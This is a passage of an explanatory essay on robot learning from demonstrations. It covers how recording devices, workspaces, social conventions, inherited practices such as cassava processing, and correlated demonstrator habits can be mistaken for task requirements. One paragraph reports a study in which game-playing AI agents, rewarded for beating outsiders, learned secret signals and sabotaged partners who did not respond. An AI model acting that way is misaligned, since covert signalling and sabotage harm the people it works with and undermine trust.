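Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, treat the recording device as a filter between what a person intends and what the robot records. They had one person demonstrate three tasks, each 100 times by guiding the arm by hand, 100 times with a virtual-reality controller and 100 times with a spacemouse, a small joystick-like knob. A spacemouse controls each axis of motion much as separate buttons would, which makes straight lines easy, and a learner could mistake those lines for the demonstrator's preference.

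One task was to turn a glass upside down, which brings the arm close to its joint limits. The paths overlapped heavily when the person guided the arm by hand and spread out more when they controlled it remotely. The variance formula would therefore suggest that the path mattered more to the person when they guided the arm by hand, even though the task was the same.

In another task, pressing the top of a sanitiser bottle, hand guidance made the recorded actions more variable. Hand guidance bypasses the controller that normally steers the arm, so the software had to replay the positions afterwards to work out the commands. The replay didn't press hard enough at first, and the software's corrections made the commands jerky. A learner might conclude from this variability that the pressing mattered little, even though it was the purpose of the task.

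Software defaults can remove a choice. In *Q-OIL*'s (2026) simulated experiments, people corrected a robot with a spacemouse, but the interface passed on only the hand's position and the opening and closing of the gripper. The experimenters left out rotation to make it easier for people to step in at the right moment. If the mug's demonstrators had used this interface, the tilt would have been as constant as the speed, whether or not they cared about it. When a tool keeps a feature constant, that constancy isn't evidence that the feature is important or unimportant.

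The layout of a workspace has subtler effects. For *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that fits in a suitcase and used it to record 1,238 demonstrations in 22 places. In one task, the two arms had to meet in mid-air to pull apart the halves of a toy egg. The average meeting point shifted from place to place even for the same operator, largely because the height and position of the suitcase changed the operator's posture. If all the recordings had come from one laboratory, the meeting point would have looked like the operator's preference. Different operators in the same place also had their own meeting zones, so a learner would need recordings from several people and several places to separate personal style from the effects of the workspace.

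A device can also partly determine how fast people demonstrate a task. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) attributes slow demonstrations to restricted views, the lack of touch, equipment delays and the mismatch between human and robot bodies. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the slowness would disappear with another device. They trained a model on two large collections of demonstrations, one from people steering robots remotely and one from people using a handheld gripper. They then used it to predict how fast someone with the gripper would have moved along the robots' paths.

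The arm sped up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 on the way between them. Some of the slowness near objects seems to have been hesitation caused by the equipment, but a learner could easily attribute all of it to concern for precision, because a careful person would also slow down there. The two collections also differ in their people and tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

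Moon and colleagues trained one policy (a program that chooses a robot's movements) on the original timing and another on the faster timing. On 120 simulated tasks, the second policy at its fastest setting moved 2.4 times as fast as the first and succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 46%. The tasks had time limits, which favoured the faster robot, but the original pace evidently wasn't necessary for success. Where two setups had different grippers, they didn't change the gripper's speed, because the mechanism rather than the person determines how fast it closes.

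### From one laboratory's camera to a million episodes

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These models don't assign reward weights, so they don't apply the variance rule. But they can come to depend on something that never changed in training, such as the camera's position.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a model called π0 that succeeded in about 65% of simulated attempts when the camera stayed where it had been during training, but in only 6% after the camera was rotated by 15 degrees. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests on another benchmark in which success fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera changed. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a finding that moving the robot's base by about 3 centimetres halves the success rate of a policy trained with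 a fixed base. The camera was in the same place in every training recording, although the demonstrators weren't trying to show that it should stay there.

Combining data from many laboratories can still leave the background correlated with the task, even though their cameras differ. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. It compared the opening images of episodes from 27 datasets and found that the datasets formed distinct clusters with very little overlap. Each project had its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, so the background was a good clue to the task.

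Xing and colleagues quantify this clue with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the camera view gives no information about the task and 1 if it gives the task away completely. For two equally large datasets with no views or tasks in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of views and tasks within each dataset, measured in bits. If each laboratory has one view and one task, C is 0 and the view identifies the task perfectly. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. Pooling the data makes the camera angle vary, so its overall variance is no longer low, but the angle now reveals which laboratory made the recording.

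Policies use such clues. In simulation, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the data. With a real arm, Xing and colleagues trained π0 on one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the angles, the robot often went for the wrong object and succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both angles raised the success rate to 75%.

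Extra variety helped only if it was spread across tasks. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero. A second laboratory with a faster controller would therefore help little with the mug if it recorded only teapots.

The recording device can also impose regularities. *ModPack* (2026) compares two ways of collecting data for the same robot. A policy trained on 102 demonstrations made by steering the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, while one trained on 221 demonstrations made with handheld grippers succeeded in 6 of 20. The second policy tended to rotate too far, apparently because the camera's perspective was different when a person wore it. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 11% of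 the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

*Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) offers a reason why mixing handheld and teleoperated demonstrations often makes policies worse. A handheld gripper records where the hand went, while teleoperation can also record where the person commanded the robot to go. The two positions are nearly the same in open space. When the robot presses on a surface, however, the commanded position may be below the surface while the gripper stays on top of it. A policy that learns only the gripper's position won't learn to push.

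### Patterns from a finger without a brain

Biomechanics researchers have also disagreed about whether constraints are being mistaken for choices. When people or animals move, recordings from many muscles can usually be reduced to a few patterns in which the activity of certain muscles rises and falls together. Many researchers take this as evidence that the nervous system controls muscles in groups, called synergies, which would make so many muscles easier to coordinate.

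Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, looked for the same patterns in index fingers from cadavers. They tied the finger's seven tendons to motors, moved the fingertip by hand and recorded how the length of each tendon changed. They then calculated the electrical activity each muscle would have produced if it had independently resisted being stretched. Two patterns accounted for more than 80% of the variation across the seven muscles, although nothing in the calculation grouped the muscles. A finger has fewer joints than muscles, so a movement that stretches one tendon necessarily stretches or slackens others.

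Kutch and Valero-Cuevas found a similar effect when a finger pushes instead of moving. They measured the force at the fingertip for all 128 combinations of active and inactive tendons, then worked out every muscle pattern that could produce a given force in each of 16 directions. The combined set of possible patterns was again simple, because the anatomy and the choice of forces excluded most alternatives. The effect was weaker in a model of the leg, where seven patterns were needed to account for 80% of the variation in 14 muscles.

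Kutch and Valero-Cuevas draw the same distinction that the choice set provides for robots. If the nervous system used only a few of many possible patterns, it must have selected them, but if only a few would have worked, we can't learn from them how it selects. They recommend modelling the limb in each experiment to find out which patterns were possible before interpreting the ones that appeared.

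Cats use the same muscle patterns to keep their balance in different stances, and these patterns push the foot in a consistent direction relative to the leg. In *Suboptimal Muscle Synergy Activation Patterns Generalize their Motor Function across Postures*, Sohn and Ting (2016) took patterns that worked in one stance of a 31-muscle model of a cat's hind leg and tried them in other stances. Randomly chosen patterns could push more than 100 degrees off target, and the patterns that took the least effort were off by about 20 degrees. Patterns selected to work in every stance stayed within about 5 degrees, though they often took more than half of the maximum possible effort. The leg's anatomy therefore allows many different patterns and can't by itself explain the cats' consistency.

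*The neural origin of muscle synergies* adds evidence from development. Babies are born with a few basic patterns of leg-muscle activity, and children gradually add to these and refine them as they learn to walk. In the wrist-muscle experiment, people kept using old mixtures of muscles when better ones were available. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas showed that simple patterns alone don't prove neural grouping, but these two findings suggest that some of the grouping is neural.

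Engineers could apply the same method to the mug task by feeding random joystick commands into the controller and logging the six features. The tilt and the distance from the vase would vary widely, but the speed wouldn't vary at all. Engineers would then know, before recording any demonstrations, how much each feature varies freely with the tool that demonstrators use.

### Limits that the robot shares

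Some limits apply to the robot as well as the demonstrator, and a learner that ignored them could plan movements the arm can't make. When people guided the arm by hand to turn over the glass, their paths bunched together near its joint limits. The robot has the same joints, so the bunching is useful to the learner.

However, the joint limit belongs in the description of what the robot can do, not in a reward weight. A weight determines how much of one thing the robot should give up for another, but a joint can't turn past its stop, no matter how much coffee that would save. With the limit in the description, the planning software searches only among possible movements, and the reward weights can represent what people want.

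Demonstrations can also fail to show the robot's limits. A person with a handheld gripper can move faster than the robot's motors allow. Moon and colleagues therefore treated the human pace as an upper bound and added a controller that slows down wherever the robot would exceed its limits on speed, acceleration or torque. With this controller, a policy trained on the recorded timing folded a towel in 97% of attempts, compared with 13% with a standard controller. The limits came from the robot's specifications, which are a more reliable source for them than the demonstrators' habits.

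A limit that somebody set on purpose is harder to interpret. An engineer may have fixed the mug's speed because a faster arm could hurt someone, in which case the robot should keep to it. If the engineer wanted to make the joystick easier to learn, the robot has no reason to. The recordings are the same either way, and the demonstrators may not know the reason, so someone has to ask the engineer or find the manual.

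If nobody can find out, the recordings still show that the coffee stays in the mug at this speed. They don't show what would happen at twice the speed, so the robot shouldn't treat the lack of evidence as a reason to go faster. It can keep the demonstrated speed by default and give it a weight of 10, the same as a habit of unknown origin. That weight is low enough for the robot to slow down if the mug starts to tip.

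## Conventions and inherited practices: arbitrary features that can still matter

The people using the joystick couldn't change the mug's speed, but they could easily have turned its handle the other way. They pointed the handle at the drinker because drinkers expect to find it there. This custom is arbitrary, since the opposite one would have worked as well, but it still matters because a guest can burn their fingers if the host ignores it.

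### A game with two good answers

The philosopher David Lewis analysed such customs in his 1969 book *Convention* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis began with coordination problems, in which everyone gains if people match their actions and there are several ways to match them.

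Suppose a guest is deep in conversation and reaches for the mug without looking. The host can put the handle on the near or far side, and the guest can reach for either. The first number in each cell is the host's payoff and the second is the guest's.

| | Guest reaches for the near side | Guest reaches for the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Handle faces the guest | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Handle faces away | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

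The two cells with payoffs of 1 are equilibria, which means neither person can do better by changing only their own action. They are equally good, so nothing in the game favours one over the other.

Now suppose the host serves many guests, and a share p of them reach for the near side. Turning the handle towards the guest pays p on average and turning it away pays 1 − p, so the advantage of facing the guest is

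p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

How much the direction of a mug's handle matters depends entirely on where guests expect the handle to be. If 95% of guests reach for the near side, a host who turns the handle away loses 0.9 per mug, so nearly all hosts will put it on the near side and the feature will have low variance. If only 5% of guests reach for the near side, the advantage of putting the handle there is −0.9, and if half of them do, it is zero.

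Lewis's definition of convention has five conditions. Everyone in a population follows a regularity in some recurring situation, and everyone expects the others to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each wants everyone to follow the regularity as long as all but one do. Each would feel the same way about some incompatible alternative if people followed that instead. Lewis also required these conditions to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He later relaxed the definition to allow exceptions.

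A convention is arbitrary because of the fifth condition but still matters because of the fourth. Variance-based inference therefore correctly assigns importance to handle direction, but it attaches that importance to the direction itself rather than to matching the local custom. The error appears when the robot moves to a town with the opposite custom, where 95% of guests reach for the far side.

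| What the robot does | Average payoff at home | Average payoff in the other town |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns the handle towards the guest | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ignores the handle, which ends up either way equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Puts the handle where local guests expect it | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A robot that values the convention for itself does almost as badly as possible in the other town, while one that disregards the handle as incidental does badly in both towns. If a robot spent half its time in each town, either mistake would reduce its overall performance by exactly the same amount.

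To get the third row, the robot needs a different feature, "the handle is where the guest expects it", which someone has to add to its list. This feature has the same value as "the handle faces the guest" in nearly every recording from home, so no amount of data from home will show which of the two should get the weight.

Demonstrators may not be able to tell us which of their habits are conventions. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still a convention. Similarly, a host who has never seen a mug served differently might sincerely say that the handle has to face the guest.

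Some conventions are also less arbitrary than others, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Suppose the near side is slightly easier to reach, so that matching there is worth 1.2 instead of 1. A host should still turn the handle to the far side once more than about 55% of guests reach there. Low variance therefore doesn't indicate whether a nearly universal custom is better than its alternative, worse or equally good.

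Departing from a custom can also bring disapproval. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who expect and want others to conform will reproach those who don't. Other philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, object that he treated this normative force as a side effect when it is part of what a convention is. The practical result for the robot is similar either way, since a guest who looks at the mug and picks it up without trouble may still be offended.

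*Convention for One* (2026) argues that one person can have conventions too, because people need to coordinate with their future selves. In one example, Kate takes a pill when she wakes in the night, then tips the bottle over so she will know later that she took it. She could just as well have used an upright bottle as the signal. A household robot that had learned to tidy shelves might stand the bottle up, and Kate might then take a second dose. A routine that looks like a mere habit can therefore serve a purpose. *Convention for One* accepts that the border between habits and conventions is vague.

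### What the task requires and what partners have settled on

A robot that works with many people would ideally store the demands of the task separately from the customs of each partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, designed software for this. It has one task module, which it uses with everybody, and a separate partner module for each person. Each module assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the software multiplies the two sets and rescales them:

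probability of an action with partner i = task module × partner module i ÷ a constant

During training, an extra term pulls the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the partners. Where only one action works, the best response is the same for every partner, so the task module concentrates on that action. Where partners have settled on different actions, the task module spreads its probability over them, and the partner modules determine the choice. For a new partner, the software keeps the task module and starts a new partner module.

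People seem to carry conventions between tasks in a way that suits this design. Shih and colleagues put 23 pairs of people in separate rooms and had them choose among four options, scoring a point if both picked the same good one. Partners saw each other's choices after each try but couldn't otherwise communicate. On their first try, pairs did well with one good option and worse with two. After five tries they moved to a second task, where they coordinated much better when it had the same two good options as the first than when it didn't.

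The design assumes something very close to the variance rule. Shih and colleagues reason that if many partners take the same action in some situation, it is probably much better than the next best one, so the task must require it. This works if partners who face two equally good options split between them, but partners who share a convention all choose the same option. If every training partner came from the town where handles face the guest, the handle's direction would end up in the task module along with keeping the mug upright.

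Suppose the task module then gave a probability of 0.98 to facing the guest and 0.02 to facing away. In the other town, the new partner module would have to favour facing away by 49 to 1 to make the two equally likely, unless further training also changed the task module. Some of the simulated partners in the experiments had varied conventions by design, which prevented this problem, but it could arise for a company that recruits its demonstrators from one city.

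### Why a new partner exposes a convention

When people share a convention, their actions fit together, so no problem draws attention to it. If a host from one town serves a guest from the other, each does what has always worked, and the guest touches hot china. The host's behaviour hasn't changed, so the mismatch must have caused the problem.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, decide which differences between teams are real differences of strategy by pairing players who trained in separate teams and measuring their score, which they call cross-play. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, two teams may walk different routes around the kitchen but divide the work in the same way. Swapping players between these teams doesn't lower the score, so the routes are probably irrelevant. But if one team always passes onions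 from the right and the other from the left, a mixed pair may fail. Sarkar and colleagues used low cross-play scores to build a varied set of conventions, and an agent trained on that set exceeded human-level performance when it played with real people.

A mixed pair can also score low because one partner treats outsiders differently. When Sarkar and colleagues rewarded software players for doing well with their own team and badly with outsiders, some learned a secret signal, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotaged the game if their partner didn't respond. Human hosts are unlikely to do this, but they may be less patient with strangers, which would lower the score even if their customs were the same.

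Swapping partners, like any comparison, can only test what differs between the two groups. Hosts in both towns keep the mug level, so the swap can't show whether tilt matters.

Even a clear drop in score doesn't identify the convention responsible. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) presents a way to locate conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint about the colour or number of a partner's cards. The team tries to build up each colour in numerical order and loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit.

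For every card played, Fukushima and Puphal calculated the exact probability that it would fail, given the literal content of the hints and all the cards the player could see. They define the convention gap as the average predicted failure rate minus the actual failure rate. The gap was 26.16 percentage points in 9,017 plays by people on a public website, 1.57 points for software agents trained to read hints only literally, and 21.68 points for the most sophisticated agents in the same series.

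The clearest human convention is the "finesse", in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play a different one. In 193 plays that fit this pattern, players had received no hint about the card they played. By the rules alone, 69.6% of such plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

The gap doesn't measure convention alone, because a partner who simply tends to give hints about playable cards will also produce a gap. The people in these games also belong to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. A larger gap doesn't mean better play either, since the most sophisticated agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people averaged 18.52.

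In a further experiment, Fukushima and Puphal prevented the agents from using particular conventions, choosing the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking any one of them lowered the score little more than blocking random plays equally often, because the agents could convey the same information by other means. Blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the reductions from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. How much a convention is used is therefore a poor guide to what would be lost without it. The handle custom also has substitutes, since a guest can look at the mug or the host can mention where the handle is. The custom matters most when neither is likely, as in a dark and noisy room.

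### What children make of agreement

Children also treat agreement between people as a reason to copy, but they seem to draw a different conclusion from it. Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013), in *Stick to the script*, showed 259 children aged three to six a video of people pushing pegs through a board in a fixed order and tapping a mallet along the way. The children then got the board and mallet, without being told to copy. The researchers scored how many of six details each child reproduced.

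| What the children watched | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|
| One person, twice | 2.48 |
| Two people in turn, once each | 3.15 |
| Two people in unison, once | 3.89 |
| Two people in unison, twice | 3.96 |

The first three groups all saw two performances, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain the differences between them. Doubling the number of performances in unison made almost no difference. A learner that only pooled the recordings and calculated variances would have treated all four groups alike, because the movements were identical in every performance.

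When the researchers asked the children to explain their actions, those who had watched two people were more likely to give an answer such as "I had to do it the way they did it". Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this is because two people who want the same result usually start from different places and have different beliefs, so they rarely make exactly the same movements. If they do, and the movements have no obvious physical purpose, a social rule is a good explanation.

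Under the variance rule, agreement is a sign that the task requires something, whereas these children apparently took it as a sign that other people require it. Both conclusions lead to copying, but they create different expectations about a new place. Someone who thinks that coffee physically requires the handle to face the guest will expect this to hold everywhere, while someone who thinks "this is how people do it here" has a reason to check what people do elsewhere.

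Legare and Nielsen generalize this contrast in *Imitation and Innovation*. On their account, children treat an action as instrumental if they think it has a physical purpose, even one they don't yet understand, and as conventional if they think its purpose is only social. They copy the result of an instrumental action and the exact manner of a conventional one. Children often can't tell which kind an action is from the movement alone, since a person may light a candle to find something in the dark or to mourn a death. So they look for other cues, such as the words people use, whether everyone does it the same way, and whether the action leaves things as they were.

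In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Children's Imitative Flexibility*, Clegg and Legare had 142 children in the United States and Vanuatu watch someone make a necklace. She touched each of three beads to her forehead before threading it. Only her introduction varied. She told some children that she was going to make a necklace, and others that everyone always does it like this.

| Children who copied the forehead touches | Told about the necklace | Told that everyone does it this way |
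|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.3% | 66.7% |
| Vanuatu | 65.5% | 71.4% |

In Clegg and Legare's study, American children were four times as likely to copy a pointless gesture after hearing one sentence saying that everyone did it that way. Children in Vanuatu mostly copied the gesture whether or not they heard this, perhaps because adults there put more value on conformity, although Clegg and Legare note that these children were also less used to one-on-one sessions with an adult. The children in Vanuatu did copy the whole sequence more faithfully when they heard the sentence.

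A child may copy a useless step without misunderstanding it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe a view on which children know that the step has no physical effect but regard it as an essential part of a larger activity, as a toast is part of a wedding dinner. Demonstrators could give a robot the same information by labelling each step of a recording as physical or customary. But the accuracy of the labels would depend on how well the demonstrators understood the steps, and the cues children use can also mislead a robot. The pause before setting down the mug changes nothing and everyone makes it, so it looks like a ritual even though it doesn't help people coordinate.

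### The poison in the cassava

Sometimes nobody can label a step correctly, because its users don't know what it does. The best-known case, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses in *The Secret of Our Success*, is the processing of cassava, a starchy root. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. According to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, people in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots, then leave them for two days before eating them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

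In a passage quoted in the forum post *Cassavas*, Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that processing manioc is meant to remove its bitter taste, so she tries leaving out the steps that seem unnecessary. Henrich told the magazine Nautilus that manioc can taste fine and still poison people slowly, causing nerve damage and leg paralysis. The symptoms may take years or decades to appear, by which time it is too late. The mother probably has no earlier cases to learn from. CIFAR notes that few people there have seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the practice.

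This is a serious problem for any learner that drops constant features whose purpose it can't find. The cassava steps hardly vary, the people who perform them can't explain them, and leaving one out has no visible effect for years. Yet the steps protect the family's health, and would even if nobody else followed them. That makes them different from a convention like the handle, but a learner couldn't tell the difference from a set of recordings.

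Henrich concludes that people do well to copy traditions they don't understand. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to the book's general view that accumulated culture, more than individual intelligence, lets humans live in so many environments. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, object more specifically to the cassava example and dispute the idea that people copy such practices blindly. They have a point about the early steps, because a cook can taste whether the bitterness has gone, but the later steps are harder to explain.

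DirectedEvolution, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers another criticism in *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, finding it more likely that earlier generations worked out the method by careful observation and passed on what they knew. The comment also suggests, as pure conjecture, that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a better ability to clear cyanide from their bodies, which could help explain why they avoid illnesses that cassava causes in Africa.

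The first objection matters for the history of the practice but much less for someone learning it today. Whether past cooks reasoned their way to the method or families with worse methods fell ill, the alternatives failed at some point. A newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a step can rely on that history. If the metabolic idea were right, the later steps might matter less to the Tukanoans, but a visitor without their metabolism would have even more reason to copy those steps.

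### Copying without being able to test

A learner that can't experiment can still compare costs. Let p now stand for the probability that a feature matters, L for the loss from dropping it if it does, and c for the cost of keeping it. Keeping it is the better choice when

p × L > c

With the starting probability of 0.2 used for the mug's features, this holds whenever the possible loss is more than five times the effort of copying. If the possible loss is a hundred times that effort, a probability of just over 1% is enough. Legare and Nielsen describe a similar argument about children, for whom copying a useless step wastes a little effort and omitting a necessary one could lead to a large loss.

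Low variance may contribute nothing to this calculation. When it comes from a habit or a fixed controller, p can stay at 0.2, and copying may still be sensible because the stakes are high. The variance formula doesn't measure those stakes, so it would give a cassava step the same weight as a pause with the same spread, even though an error in the cassava step could cripple someone.

The comparison also shows when to stop copying. Turning a handle takes the robot almost no effort, so it should keep the custom even if it is probably pointless. Keeping the usual distance from the vase is easy on a wide table, but on the narrow one it tips a full mug, which makes c much larger. If a cassava variety contains little cyanide, most of the quarter of each day's work spent removing it would be wasted.

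The defence of tradition is weaker when a practice is recent. Amazonian cooks inherited a method with a long record, in a place where the alternatives could do harm. People who learned to serve coffee from a video last month may all behave just as uniformly, but nobody has had time to find out what happens if they do it differently. A learner can therefore learn more from the age and origin of a practice than from its variance, but recordings usually include neither.

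If everyone copies everything out of caution, nobody produces the failures or improvements that others could learn from. London's commuters, for example, didn't find better routes until a strike forced them to look. A thousand robots that all copy the same recordings would have this problem on a larger scale.

A robot can often learn what it needs to know about a convention by watching, without experimenting. Suppose it arrives in a new town and thinks the two handle customs are equally likely there. If 95% of people follow the local custom, seeing one guest reach for the far side raises the odds that handles face away to 19 to 1, and seeing a second raises them to 361 to 1. Watching would be far less useful in a village that had shortened its cassava recipe, because the food would taste good and the neighbours would look healthy, possibly for years.

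## Quirks shared by a whole pool of demonstrators

A shared quirk is an incidental regularity that appears across a whole pool of demonstrators but doesn't help anyone coordinate. For example, the demonstrators all pause before the mug touches the table because they copied a training video. Nobody relies on this pause the way guests rely on finding the handle where local custom puts it.

Recruiting more people mostly solved the side offset problem, but it does nothing about the pause as long as every recruit watches the video first.

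### How much each extra person adds

Suppose each person's value differs from the one the task calls for by an error with variance s². If the errors are independent, the average over n people has variance s²/n, so averaging over a hundred people reduces the variance to a hundredth of s².

People with a common background tend to err in the same direction. The correlation r between two people's errors measures this tendency. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effect of such a correlation for repeated answers from a language model, and the same steps work for people. The sum of n errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², and averaging divides the total by n²:

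variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²·(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term in the last bracket shrinks as more people join, but the first stays at r however many there are. Comparing this with s²/n gives the number of independent people who would be worth as much as the pool:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

| Correlation r | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit, 1/r |
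|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the correlation between people's habits is 0.3, averaging over a hundred people reduces the error about as much as averaging over three independent people, and adding another nine hundred barely helps. In the vase example, people's usual offsets had a standard deviation of 9 centimetres. The average over a hundred people would typically be off by 0.9 centimetres if their habits were independent, but by about 5 centimetres if they had partly learned from one another and the correlation were 0.3.

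Researchers have measured correlations of this size in panels of AI models that act as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still did better than any single judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family helped more than a new prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar result in its title, for judges from seven model families.

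### Why the recordings don't reveal the correlation

Researchers need to know the right answers to calculate the correlation between judges' errors. Demonstrations don't come with the right answers, and researchers can't work them out from how much the recordings vary.

The correlation r describes how people's errors would vary together across many possible pools. If other companies had recruited other people and shown them other videos, each pool would have had a different shared constant. Within a single pool, that constant adds nothing to the spread. The variance the software measures is therefore about (1 − r)·s² instead of s², and that one number can't determine both r and s².

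Suppose the pauses in the mug recordings have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The same recordings could occur with very different values of r. If every pool would pause for the same time on average, r is 0. If the pools' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, r is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, and a hundred demonstrators give about as much information as one.

Software that assumes independence will also underestimate its error. In the offset example with r = 0.3, it would calculate from the visible spread that the average of a hundred people is accurate to within about 0.75 centimetres, but the typical error is more than six times as large.

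Agreement on the right answer can also look like shared error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how strongly a language model's repeated judgments of the same item depend on one another. Two models that reason before answering at first appeared to have much higher correlations than the rest. The difference disappeared once the calculation treated correct and incorrect items separately, because an accurate model gives the same verdict each time. We can't sort the mug's features this way because the robot is still trying to learn which ones matter.

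### How a pool comes to share a quirk

Written instructions can have the same effect as the training video. *TacMind* (2026), a paper on robots that use touch, advises operators to avoid unnecessary movement, abrupt acceleration and large differences between demonstrations of the same task. It makes an exception for motions that safety and robustness require. The advice is sensible, but a learner that doesn't know about it could conclude that the task itself requires short, smooth paths.

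Instructions can also remove something the robot needs. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pick up a block that was out of its view, using the nearer arm. In some demonstrations, the operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. A robot trained on those chose the correct arm in 53% of 30 trials, little better than guessing. A robot trained on demonstrations that included leaning over to look first chose correctly every time. An operator told to keep demonstrations short might well have left out the leaning.

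Shared quirks can also come from how participants are recruited and instructed. For one robot study in *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited participants through social media and campus advertisements, and their average age was 22. In a second study, the experimenter first showed participants how to guide the robot through the task and asked for smooth, natural demonstrations. These are ordinary practices, but people who have all watched one experimenter may hold the arm the way the experimenter did.

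Demonstrators who work together also copy one another, often for good reasons. In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants repeatedly saw new public data and other people's opinions, and imitating each other improved their performance. But imitation is useful only in moderation, because if everyone ignored the data and copied everyone else, nobody would contribute new information. A company that lets new operators watch experienced ones may get better demonstrations but fewer independent ones.

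A shared source of labels seems to affect AI judges similarly. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges on three collections of rated answers. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on the two collections rated by people and 0.71 on the one whose reference ratings came from GPT-4. *RoPoLL* attributes the higher figure to judges having learned from similar scoring guidelines. Some of the correlation may come from judges agreeing because they are right, but the comparison suggests that adding judges helps less when they share an origin with the reference ratings.

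### Choosing the most consistent demonstrations

Engineers often treat consistency as a sign of quality, and the results of Sakr and colleagues give some support for this. In the first study, 24 people guided a robot's arm by hand around a box to press buttons. In the second, 30 people guided a robot to carry a bottle of liquid under an obstacle without tilting or jerking it too much. The researchers measured how much each person's repetitions differed in path length, smoothness, effort and several other respects. Software then sorted the sets of demonstrations into a consistent group and an inconsistent one, and the researchers trained the same learning program on each set.

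| Task | Average success after consistent demonstrations | After inconsistent demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, positions from the demonstrations | 76% | 24% |
| Buttons, new positions | 63% | 22% |
| Bottle, positions from the demonstrations | 79% | 25% |
| Bottle, new positions | 81% | 49% |

These differences are large, and consistency is easy to measure before any training. Consistency also improved with practice. On the button task, average success rose from 52% with people's first round of demonstrations to 85% with their sixth. Some beginners forced the robot's shoulder to its limit to get past the box before they found an easier way around.

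However, Sakr and colleagues describe the link between consistency and success as an association. The inconsistent demonstrations also had longer and jerkier paths on average, so clumsiness may have caused both the inconsistency and the failures. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that path length and jerkiness correlate with quality in some tasks and datasets but not in others.

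The measure also compares people only with themselves. Sakr and colleagues point out that someone who reliably takes a longer path can still score high. The woman who always steers wide of the vase and everyone who pauses would therefore pass. Success rates wouldn't reveal either quirk, because the mug still arrives full after a detour or a one-second delay.

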